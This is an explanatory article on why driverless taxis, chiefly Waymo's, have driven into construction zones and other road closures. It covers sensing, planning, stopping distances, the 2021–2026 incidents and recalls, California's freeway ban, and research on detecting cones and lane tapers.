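# Driverless taxis that enter construction zones and downed power lines: why it happens and how to test for it

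## How a driverless taxi decides where it may drive

A driverless taxi is a car that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called the automated driving system (ADS). Most of the public record on such cars in the United States concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Temporarily closed roads have given these cars particular trouble. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

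Regulators separate driving from trip planning. In California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's rules, the "dynamic driving task" covers everything that happens in real time, such as steering, braking and responding to objects, but not trip scheduling or the choice of destinations and waypoints. An operator that hears of a closure beforehand can therefore route the car another way. Otherwise, the automated driving system (ADS) has to detect the closure from sensor data while the car is moving.

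### One trip through the system

Before Waymo opens service in a new area, it maps the streets, including lane markings, kerbs and stop signs, according to the company's account. During a trip, the software matches live sensor data against this map to work out the car's position, since satellite signals can drop out. Routing software picks the streets that lead to the destination. The map shows the road as it stood at the last update. If a crew closes the right lane at nine in the evening, the map won't show the closure unless someone reports it.

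A driverless taxi senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for its sixth-generation vehicle, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Cameras detect colour and lettering. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure distance, which lets it map the surroundings in three dimensions by day or night. Radar measures distance and speed and works in rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2026) argues for combining them because lidar and radar can compensate when a camera's view is limited. That argument is good for locating objects but weaker for reading them, because lidar and radar are poor substitutes for a camera when the taxi needs to read the words on an orange sign.

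Perception software turns this data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, and into an estimate of drivable space, meaning the surface around the car that nothing solid occupies. Prediction software then works out several paths that each road user might take. (Construction zones strain this step too, because workers on foot and reversing lorries do not keep to lanes.)

The planner is the part of the ADS that chooses the car's path and speed. A typical planner compares many candidate paths for the next few seconds and penalizes each for things like passing close to a pedestrian, braking hard or falling behind traffic. It selects the path with the lowest total penalty, the car follows the beginning of that path, and the planner repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

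In current systems, these steps overlap more than the description suggests. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes a single large model in which an encoder merges the camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) interprets the scene, and a decoder produces both driving actions and predictions about other road users. An August post by Waymo (2026) describes fast processing for immediate control alongside slower reasoning by the vision-language model for rare and complicated scenes. The company does not favour handing the whole job to one network, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems brings risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The steps are still useful for sorting failures, but when one model performs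 several of them, an investigator may struggle to tell whether a car failed to recognise a closure or recognised it and drove in anyway.

### Free space and permitted space

For any patch of road ahead, the planner must determine whether the space is physically free and whether the car is permitted to use it and can do so safely. On an ordinary street the two answers nearly always agree, because an empty traffic lane is usually open to the car. At a closure, a lane can be empty even though the car is not permitted to enter it or cannot do so safely.

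The gap between two cones along a lane is often wide enough for a car, and lidar will correctly measure an opening there. Human drivers treat the row as a wall because they have learned what it means, but lidar measurements alone don't include that meaning. A power line sagging across a street at windscreen height raises a similar problem, since a check of the road surface alone would find nothing wrong. A planner that penalises delay may even give a good score to an empty closed lane beside a traffic jam. The safety engineer Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, suspects that Waymo's cars used closed roadway to get round backed-up traffic.

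Cones and flaggers (workers who direct traffic by hand) often send vehicles onto a shoulder or across a painted centre line, where the stored map forbids driving. The automated driving system (ADS) then has to use these areas while staying out of normally open lanes within the same few hundred metres, so following the map more strictly would not solve the problem.

The distinction also matters outside construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect notice filed with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Those signals forbid passing even when nothing blocks the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers flooded roads, describes a different failure, in which the car detected the hazard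 but responded wrongly. On faster roads, it might slow down after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to cross, but not stop.

### Construction zones and storm damage

The US federal manual on traffic signs and markings divides a construction zone into four areas, in a standard order. The first is the advance warning area, where signs on a freeway can begin half a mile or more before the work. In the transition area, a slanting row of cones or drums, called a taper, guides traffic out of the closed lane. The activity area contains the workers and machines, often with a stretch of road left empty in front of them as a buffer. In the termination area, traffic returns to its normal lanes.

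The buffer protects workers from a driver who brakes late, but it also means that an automated car that has passed through the taper has clear road ahead. Its collision-avoidance functions have nothing to react to until machines or workers come into range, so the car must rely on the signs and the taper to recognize the work zone before then. A car that joins from a ramp or a side street may encounter only some of them.

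Storm damage follows no set pattern. Branches, whole trees, mud, standing water, roofing, toppled signs and fallen wires may lie on the road, and traffic signals may be dark. Police or residents may have marked the spot with tape or a parked vehicle, or nobody may have reached it yet. Cameras cannot rule out that a fallen wire is live, because a live line can look exactly like a dead one.

### The distance needed to stop

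Recognition has to come early enough to be of use, and a standard formula gives the minimum distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. The car covers a distance of v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. We take t = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s², which is firm braking at about half the acceleration of gravity.

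| Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 6.7 m | 18.0 m | about 25 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 14.5 m | 84.4 m | about 99 m |

The distance quadruples when the speed slightly more than doubles, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Both inputs are fairly optimistic assumptions. If a wet surface or a vehicle behind limits deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs about 155 m to stop from 65 mph.

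These figures are well within the 500 m that Waymo gives as its sensing range, a distance that takes about 17 seconds to cover at 65 mph. Sensor range is therefore probably not what limits the car on a straight road with a clear view. The outcome depends on how far ahead of the closure the software classifies the lane as closed, and each further second of uncertainty at freeway speed uses up 29 m. To count as staying out, the car must also stop or change lanes before the line of cones, not just before the first worker.

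### Missed closures and false alarms

An ADS can mistake a real closure for open road (a false negative) or open road for a closure (a false positive). A cone left on the verge, or an orange sign still standing after the crew has left, can cause a false positive. A false negative can put a car among workers. A false positive can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on a freeway for no visible reason risks being hit from behind, and one that stays stopped blocks the street and may delay an ambulance.

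Software that scores how much a scene resembles a closure needs a threshold at which to act. For a given detector, a lower threshold catches more real closures but raises more false alarms. Because closures are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 stretches of road contain a closure, and that the detector catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the open stretches. It will find 99 closures, miss one, and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real. A developer who looks mainly at smooth rides and stranded cars has a strong incentive to raise the threshold. The detector will then miss more closures, and these misses seldom show up in testing.

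A car can ease this trade-off by slowing down when it is unsure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists failure to recognise the construction zone as one possible cause of the freeway incursions, and the remedy includes lowering the car's speed whenever it detects that it *may* be in such a zone. A false alarm delays passengers by a few seconds, but if the zone is real, slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 99 m to 51 m. The measure does not help when the software classifies a closure as ordinary road.

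### When the car should not continue

An ADS is designed to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A company can include construction zones in the ODD, in which case the car must drive through them correctly, or exclude them, in which case it must stay out. Either way, the ADS has to recognise the zone in time.

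Limits work better when the operator can enforce them without relying on the car's perception. As an interim response to the flooding defect, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the regulator's power to impose its own limits on location, speed and weather.

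If the car leaves its ODD or suffers a serious fault, the ADS is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition. The California draft describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Regulators took the term from the engineering standard SAE J3016, where the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised it as ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 amendment in which United Nations drafters of global rules replace the term with "mitigated risk condition" in one passage. This more modest term seems right for closures, because a car that stops in a live freeway lane, in the path of a reversing lorry or against a fallen wire is still in danger.

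Backup systems also don't help much when a car enters an empty closed lane. Waymo's cars have a second computer that stops the vehicle if it detects a failure of the primary system, and independent collision-avoidance systems that detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Neither backup is triggered if the primary computer is running normally and nothing is in front of the car.

That leaves remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer a car's questions or suggest a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. Staff can tell the car that a lane is closed or ask it to use a particular lane, according to a Waymo post quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. Remote assistance suits a case described in the newsletter Changing Lanes, where crews have narrowed two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line and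 others have fallen over, so the car cannot tell which lane is closed. In the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026), Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, named an "unusual road closure" as a reason for requesting assistance.

According to Waymo's letter in the same collection, staff do not watch the cars continuously, and about 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. They answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the company does not intend the service for avoiding collisions. A car at 65 mph travels 87 m in three seconds, so advice about a closure mainly helps a car that has already slowed down or sent its request early. Waymo's staff do not steer the cars, whereas Tesla's can drive one remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J.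 Markey. Waymo's ADS can reject staff suggestions, but this is an imperfect safeguard, since the same report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

Waymo says its cars request advice from remote staff when they meet an ambiguous situation. The larger gap is that if the software classifies a closed lane as ordinary open road, it detects no ambiguity, and the car can drive in without sending a request.

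## Recorded cases of driverless taxis entering construction zones

An incursion occurs when a driverless vehicle enters a closed lane, ramp or street, whether or not it hits anything. The earlier incursions happened on city streets, where the car usually got stuck and blocked traffic. Since April 2026, incursions have also happened on freeways, where the cars kept driving at speed.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader among robotaxi companies. Waymo's recall filings also list incursions that caused no crash and might otherwise have stayed private. The lack of similar lists for Tesla, Amazon's Zoox or the Chinese operator Pony.ai is therefore weak evidence that their cars handle closures any better.

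### City streets, 2021 to 2025

In May 2021, a Waymo minivan carrying one passenger stopped in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, at a right turn onto a road where cones closed off a lane. It blocked traffic, then drove off again as the company's roadside crew arrived, and an employee eventually took the wheel. No one was hurt. Waymo said that remote staff had given the car incorrect guidance. This was closer to a false alarm than to an incursion, since the car stopped at the cones when it could have continued in an open lane.

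In August 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into a paving site in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete. Cruise confirmed that the car had entered a construction area. Fresh concrete is about as flat as asphalt, so it would probably register as drivable on lidar. To avoid it, a car has to rely on the markings around the site or the appearance of the concrete.

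The next San Francisco case involved six Waymo cars. At about 9:30 p.m. on 16 April 2024, a car returning to its depot came to a closed road at an on-ramp to Highway 101. According to Waymo's account in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), it pulled over in a coned-off area, which the company called a safe location outside the traffic lane. Other vehicles then followed it into the closure, some with human drivers and some without. A person in the queue wrote on Reddit that people eventually moved cones and a construction sign to let traffic through, but that a city bus could not take the detour. Waymo sent a roadside team, which cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

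Waymo said the first car could not reroute because the only other path was the freeway, and at the time the company used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver in the car. Waymo had kept freeways out of the ODD for safety, but this left the car with no permitted way forward once the street was closed. The car could still have stopped before the cones. Waymo described the coned-off area as a safe place to pull over, which suggests that the software treated empty space as available.

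In June 2024, police in Phoenix stopped a Waymo car that had driven into an oncoming lane near roadworks. The company blamed inconsistent construction signs. A car that misreads signs directing traffic across the centre line can end up facing oncoming vehicles without entering the closed part of the road.

The most serious fall happened in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, China, on 6 August 2025. A car from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the technology company Baidu, dropped into a construction pit about three metres deep. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the only passenger, a woman, was unharmed and climbed out on a wooden ladder that bystanders lowered. Witnesses said that the road had been dug up for municipal works and that barricades and warning signs surrounded the hole.

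It remained unclear whether the car hit the barrier before it fell. If the car passed through an opening, its software missed both the closure and the missing road surface. If it struck the barrier, it also failed to avoid a solid object, which is a more basic fault. Baidu responded, without explaining the fall, that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had covered more than 100 million km in trial operations without a liability accident.

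Baidu also has remote drivers, which Waymo lacks. Staff at its Yongchuan base can use a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car that runs into trouble, according to The Standard. The newspaper does not report whether anyone was connected to this car.

### Phoenix, April 2026

For years Waymo routed its cars around freeways, even though this made trips longer. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, has described freeway driving as very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. Freeway service began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September.

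The first freeway incursions in Waymo's recall filings occurred about five months after the launch. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more incursions of the same kind followed on 19 April. The filing, which NHTSA published, does not name the ramps or state whether the cars carried passengers, and it mentions no collision.

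Waymo described the construction zones as "pre-planned", so each closure had been scheduled before the cars set out. Either the information did not reach Waymo or its software did not act on it. The signs could also have kept the cars out, but Waymo acknowledged that its cars did not recognise them.

Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, nine days after the first incursion and one day after the other five. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, which included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The filing does not include an end date for these restrictions or list the cities they covered. Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways on 18 May.

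### The San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026

On that day, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction. They drove between the cones separating the closed lane from the one next to it, rather than passing a closed ramp. Better handling of ramp closures would have done little to prevent this, because a car can join a freeway legally and reach the cones several miles later.

Waymo stated in the filing that the ADS had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The company did not specify which explanation applied to each of the seven cars, so the filing does not show how many detected the closure and went in anyway.

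Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling in a Waymo from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco one night in May. About five minutes into the journey along Highway 101, the car came to a construction zone. Slade recalls in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that it first tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and the couple heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the construction zone, took an exit and ended up in a residential neighbourhood.

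In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade said the lanes were merging, one had disappeared, and he could not tell where another had gone. There were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40. He took an Uber home that night and had used Waymo only once more by the time ABC7 reported his story in June.

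Neither report gives the exact date of Slade's ride, so it may or may not have been one of the seven on 18 May, though the month and region match. A frightened passenger may misjudge a car's speed, but Waymo itself reported that its cars might "drive at speed" in construction zones. Acceleration also makes sense if the software had classified the closed lane as ordinary road, free of the merging traffic. A driver who strays through cones by mistake usually slows down at once, whereas this car seems to have driven as if the route were clear.

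### The June recall and the return to freeways

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May and again restricted freeway driving, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. The company paused freeway rides in all four cities where it then offered them. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. An acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026) gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report.

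Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. These were the cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could install new software itself and had no customers to notify.

The filing exists in two versions. In the first, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software to avoid construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". In the more specific version of 2 July, the new software was meant to slow the car in possible construction zones, recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards and improve the car's response to emergency vehicles in them. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identified pre-planned construction zones and gave remote staff more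 ways to help a car that had already entered one.

That last change suggests that Waymo expected some incursions to continue. Neither version describes how the company tested the update or reports how often the new software recognised a closure that the old software had missed.

Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways. According to the July filing, Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Press reports put the return about a month later. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives the same date for Phoenix, the first city where freeway service resumed.

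Both dates could be right, because "began to resume freeway operations" could refer to empty cars or employee rides, while the July reports describe rides for the public. Clubic also describes the return as gradual. No source confirms this explanation, but it fits the dates better than an error by either side. If it is right, Waymo ran the new software on freeways for about a month before it offered public rides there again.

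### Eleven more incursions

Incidents continued after the update. In its next recall filing, Waymo listed eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

As a further precaution, Waymo changed the approved scope of its operations on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's French translation of a Reuters report, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. The last three incidents happened three days later, when three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Narrowing the scope can reduce the number of closures a fleet encounters, but it doesn't help a car that still encounters one.

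Waymo's taxis kept entering construction zones after the June update, so the remedy was incomplete, but the counts before and after it can't show how much it helped. Waymo's first filing lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and its second lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown in the meantime and Austin had joined the freeway network, so the number of incursions per freeway mile may well have fallen. The first filing also mentions "other events" that it does not describe, so 13 may be an undercount.

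Fifteen of the 24 incursions happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, and on a busy freeway several of them can reach it in one night. If that is what happened, the 24 incursions came from far fewer difficult closures, and a prompt report from the first car at each one could have kept the others out.

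### When the Burlingame incursion happened

California's DMV later singled out three Waymo cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Department spokesman Jonathan Groveman dated the incursions to 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the same date.

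Other evidence points to 9 November as the date of the Burlingame incursion. According to Waymo's filing, three cars entered coned-off lanes that day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places the incursion in the previous week. However, it also places a police incident from 6 November in that week, so its wording was probably loose.

Most likely, there were two groups of three cars. The first entered the Burlingame closure on 5 November and is included in the eight incidents that Waymo counted up to 6 November. Waymo narrowed its operations the next day, and a second group entered closed lanes on 9 November. However, the DMV's public statement, issued more than a week later, mentions only one group of three, so there may have been a single event that one account misdated. Waymo's total is eleven in either case.

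### The police traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco encountered a closure with no cones. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared, a procedure called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which leaves an empty stretch of road ahead of them. Hogan found his first traffic break confusing too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

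According to Freedom Bunker, the Waymo car moved past the slowed traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers says it also drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that route too. Several officers had to use their vehicles to hold it back. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. A video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views.

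No crash was reported, and the published accounts do not mention whether anyone was in the car. The danger was to the people clearing debris further ahead, who would have assumed that the road behind them was empty. In its public statements, Waymo focused on the construction zones and did not explain how the car had interpreted the patrol cars. The car may not have recognised the patrol cars' manoeuvre as a closure, or it may have treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

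### California's order and the national pause

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The order, which became public on 17 November, restricted Waymo's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment but did not affect its service on surface streets.

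The department gained the power to act this selectively when it revised its rules on autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls the revision the most significant update since driverless cars became legal to test and deploy in the state in 2018.

The order has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV also stressed that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the 18 May incidents. A second assurance that new software had solved the problem would therefore be a weak basis for lifting the order.

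Waymo went further than California required and suspended commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson told Kelety that the suspension took effect on the same Wednesday as the order and that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo kept operating on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could make rides longer and change what they cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Waymo therefore has a commercial reason to resume freeway rides quickly.

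### The second freeway recall

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, and further details became public on 24 November. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, quotes a company statement that attributed the defect to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there. Eleven incidents in 40 days suggest that these circumstances were not very unusual for a fleet of this size, even if any single car seldom met them.

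The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. The June recall covered only the fifth generation. The sixth generation has a different set of sensors, so its inclusion suggests that the fault lies mainly in software the two share, although Waymo may have included the newer cars as a precaution. When Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Until it has one, the cars stay off freeways.

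Waymo filed another recall on the same day, concerning police and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision on 8 May, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280. The shared date does not mean that the update was a response to the traffic break, or that it would have helped.

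### What failed in each case

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer outside Waymo, has offered an explanation that covers several of the freeway cases. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo's cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples rather than from rules that engineers write. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. This explanation fits the 18 May incursions well but is harder to confirm, because Waymo disputes that it relies on a single end-to-end network and has not published internal data showing what its cars recognised.

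The table sorts the cases by the step that failed. Where the sources support more than one explanation, it lists them together.

| What failed | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge of the closure, then recognition of signs | Phoenix freeways, 11 and 19 April 2026, six incursions | The construction zones were pre-planned, and the cars drove past ramp-closure signs |
| Recognition of the construction zone, its priority over other hazards, or both | Bay Area freeways, 18 May 2026, seven cars | Waymo gave both causes and did not separate them |
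| Recognition of an altered road layout | Phoenix, June 2024, one car in an oncoming lane | Waymo blamed inconsistent signs |
| Choice of route | San Francisco on-ramp, April 2024, six cars | The first car's only other path was a freeway that it could not use without a human driver |
| Remote assistance | Chandler, May 2021, one car | Waymo said that staff gave incorrect guidance |
| Response to police, for an unknown reason | Interstate 280, 6 November 2026, one car | Video and the highway patrol's account show what the car did, but not why |
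| Not established | US freeways, 1 October to 9 November 2026, 11 incursions | Waymo's statement refers only to "unusual circumstances" |
| Not established | Chongqing, 6 August 2025, one car | Witnesses described barricades and signs, but it is unclear whether the car hit them |
| Not established | San Francisco, August 2023, one Cruise car | Cruise confirmed that the car entered a construction area |

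## Recognising a construction zone from cones, signs and altered lanes

A detector can find every cone in view without establishing that a lane is closed. A slanting row of thirteen cones closes a freeway lane, but a cone can also stand alone in a car park without closing anything. To recognise a closure, the software has to group the cones into a line and work out which side is closed. It then has to compare the result with the painted lanes and the stored map, and account for signs, arrow boards and workers. According to *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), earlier research on automated driving in construction zones dealt mainly with perception and less with how a car should act on what it perceives.

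### A closed freeway lane under the US manual

Road crews in the United States follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes. The part on roadworks, FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), has a formula for the length of the taper at a closed lane. For speeds of 45 mph or more it is:

L = W·S

L is the length of the taper in feet, W the width of the closed lane in feet and S the speed limit in mph. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs a taper of L = W·S = 12 × 65 = 780 feet. At 40 mph or less the formula is L = W·S²/60, which gives 180 feet for the same lane at 30 mph. The cone spacing in feet should be no more than the speed limit in mph within the taper, and no more than twice the speed limit beyond it.

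| 12-foot lane | 30 mph street | 65 mph freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Taper length | 180 ft (55 m) | 780 ft (238 m) |
| Widest spacing in the taper | 30 ft | 65 ft |
| Cones in the taper at that spacing | 7 | 13 |
| Sideways step from one cone to the next | 2 ft | 1 ft |
| Angle between taper and lane | 3.8° | 0.9° |
| Widest spacing beyond the taper | 60 ft | 130 ft |

These spacings are guidance, and states can amend them. California has its own version, Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026). Roundabout Tech's *Part 6K TTC Zone Channelizing Devices*, a third-party copy of the state's text, refers to an additional table of maximum spacings, so cones on a Bay Area freeway may be closer together than this.

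A car is about 7 feet wide, so it fits through any of these gaps, but some are much easier to enter than others. In the freeway taper, each cone stands one foot further into the lane than the last, and a car that kept straight on would hit about seven of them. To pass between two, it would have to move about 6 feet sideways within 65 feet of road. In slow traffic that is an easy turn, but at 65 mph the car covers the distance in 0.7 seconds and would have to swerve violently. Beyond the taper, the cones stand along the lane line, and the car has up to 1.4 seconds to move 7 feet, which is enough time for a brisk lane change. The seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones along the lane line in May 2026.

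FHWA requires cones to be soft enough for a vehicle to hit without damage, so they cannot stop a car. It also advises against concrete or steel barriers for a merging taper, except in low-speed urban areas. An ADS therefore needs some form of rule against crossing a row of cones.

Warning signs come much earlier than the cones. On a freeway, the recommended minimum spacing puts three signs about 1,000, 2,500 and 5,140 feet before the taper. A car at 65 mph passes the first sign 54 seconds before it reaches a cone. Software that can read the signs therefore has plenty of time to respond, but software that relies on the cones alone has only the time left once it detects them.

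### Finding the devices

Ordinary driving datasets contain few construction zones. The widely used nuScenes has only 19 sequences that include one. More specialised datasets include CODA, which covers rare objects, and RoSA, which outlines highway construction zones. The largest public one is ROADWork, from Carnegie Mellon University. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,416 labelled images of more than 5,000 construction zones in 18 US cities. The team took about a third of the images in Pittsburgh with an iPhone and selected the rest from road-inspection videos. The labels cover 15 kinds of object, from cones and drums to workers and police vehicles, along with 360 different sign texts. Each scene also has a written description, and many include the path the filming car then drove.

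Ghosh and colleagues first tried two general-purpose detectors, which are meant to find any object a user names in words. The better one scored 4.2 in average precision (AP), a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. Mask R-CNN, an older standard detector, scored 29.9 after training on ROADWork. Pasting extra copies of labelled objects into the training images raised this to 30.4.

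AP penalises boxes that fit an object loosely and weights rare categories as heavily as common ones, so a score of 30 does not mean that the detector finds 30% of cones. With a more lenient standard for the boxes, the same detector scored 48.3. The jump from 4.2 mostly shows how little the general-purpose models had learned about roadworks, and a taxi company with its own recordings could probably do much better. The effect of object size is harder to remove with training. The detector scored 43.8 on large objects and 16 on small ones, and a cone looks small when it is still far enough away for detection to be useful.

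Construction-zone objects also look different from place to place. Even detectors adapted to new cities scored lower than a detector trained on every city, by 5.4 points for cones, 12.6 for drums and 20.7 for vertical panels (striped boards on posts). A company that opens service in a new city should therefore expect somewhat worse detection until it has collected local examples.

To pick out construction zones from millions of unlabelled images, the researchers also wrote a rule for whole scenes. An image counts if it has at least three relevant objects, of at least two kinds, that together fill a tenth of the picture. Using this rule on BDD100K, a large driving dataset, their trained detector found 411 images, of which 84.9% showed construction zones. The better general-purpose detector found 32, of which 52.4% were correct. The rule works for searching archives, but it would warn a car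 too late, because objects that fill a tenth of the picture are already very close.

### Grouping cones into a line

*SAGE*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison study by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), identifies a taper when at least four channelizing devices on one side of the road line up at an angle to the car's heading. The researchers used this rule to sort test scenes, not to control a car, but it gives a sense of how much a car has to detect to recognise a taper.

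At the widest freeway spacing, four cones span 195 feet (59 m) and shift only 3 feet sideways. A car needs 99 m to stop from 65 mph, so to recognise the taper from four cones in time, it must detect the fourth from about 158 m away. With the camera values that Liu and colleagues use for ROADWork's images, a 28-inch cone, the minimum height for freeways, would be roughly 15 pixels tall at 99 m and 9 pixels tall at 158 m. The ROADWork detector did worst on objects in this size range. A sharper camera or a longer lens would capture more pixels, but the taxi would still have to detect a slant of less than one degree from a few small shapes.

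Lidar probably helps most here. A camera system has to estimate a cone's distance from its size or position in the image, and at long range a small error can hide the slant. Lidar avoids that error, and the cones' reflective bands return its pulses strongly. But it returns few points from a distant cone. If the beams are a tenth of a degree apart (an assumed figure), about four rows strike a 28-inch cone at 99 m and two or three at 158 m. SAGE uses ROADWork's phone-camera images, so neither study measures how much lidar improves recognition.

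The four-device rule can also indicate a lane closure where there is none. On a bend, cones along the verge lie at an angle to the car's heading, so the software has to compare the row of cones with the curve of the road, using the lane markings and the map.

### Deciding which side is closed

A straight row of cones on a lane line looks much the same whether the left or the right lane is closed. The taper at the start of the row shows which lane is closed, but a car that joined from a ramp or was driving behind a lorry may not have seen it. In the SAGE test set, the sorting rule found a taper in 237 of 2,306 scenes. Another 457 scenes had channelizing devices but no taper, workers or work vehicles.

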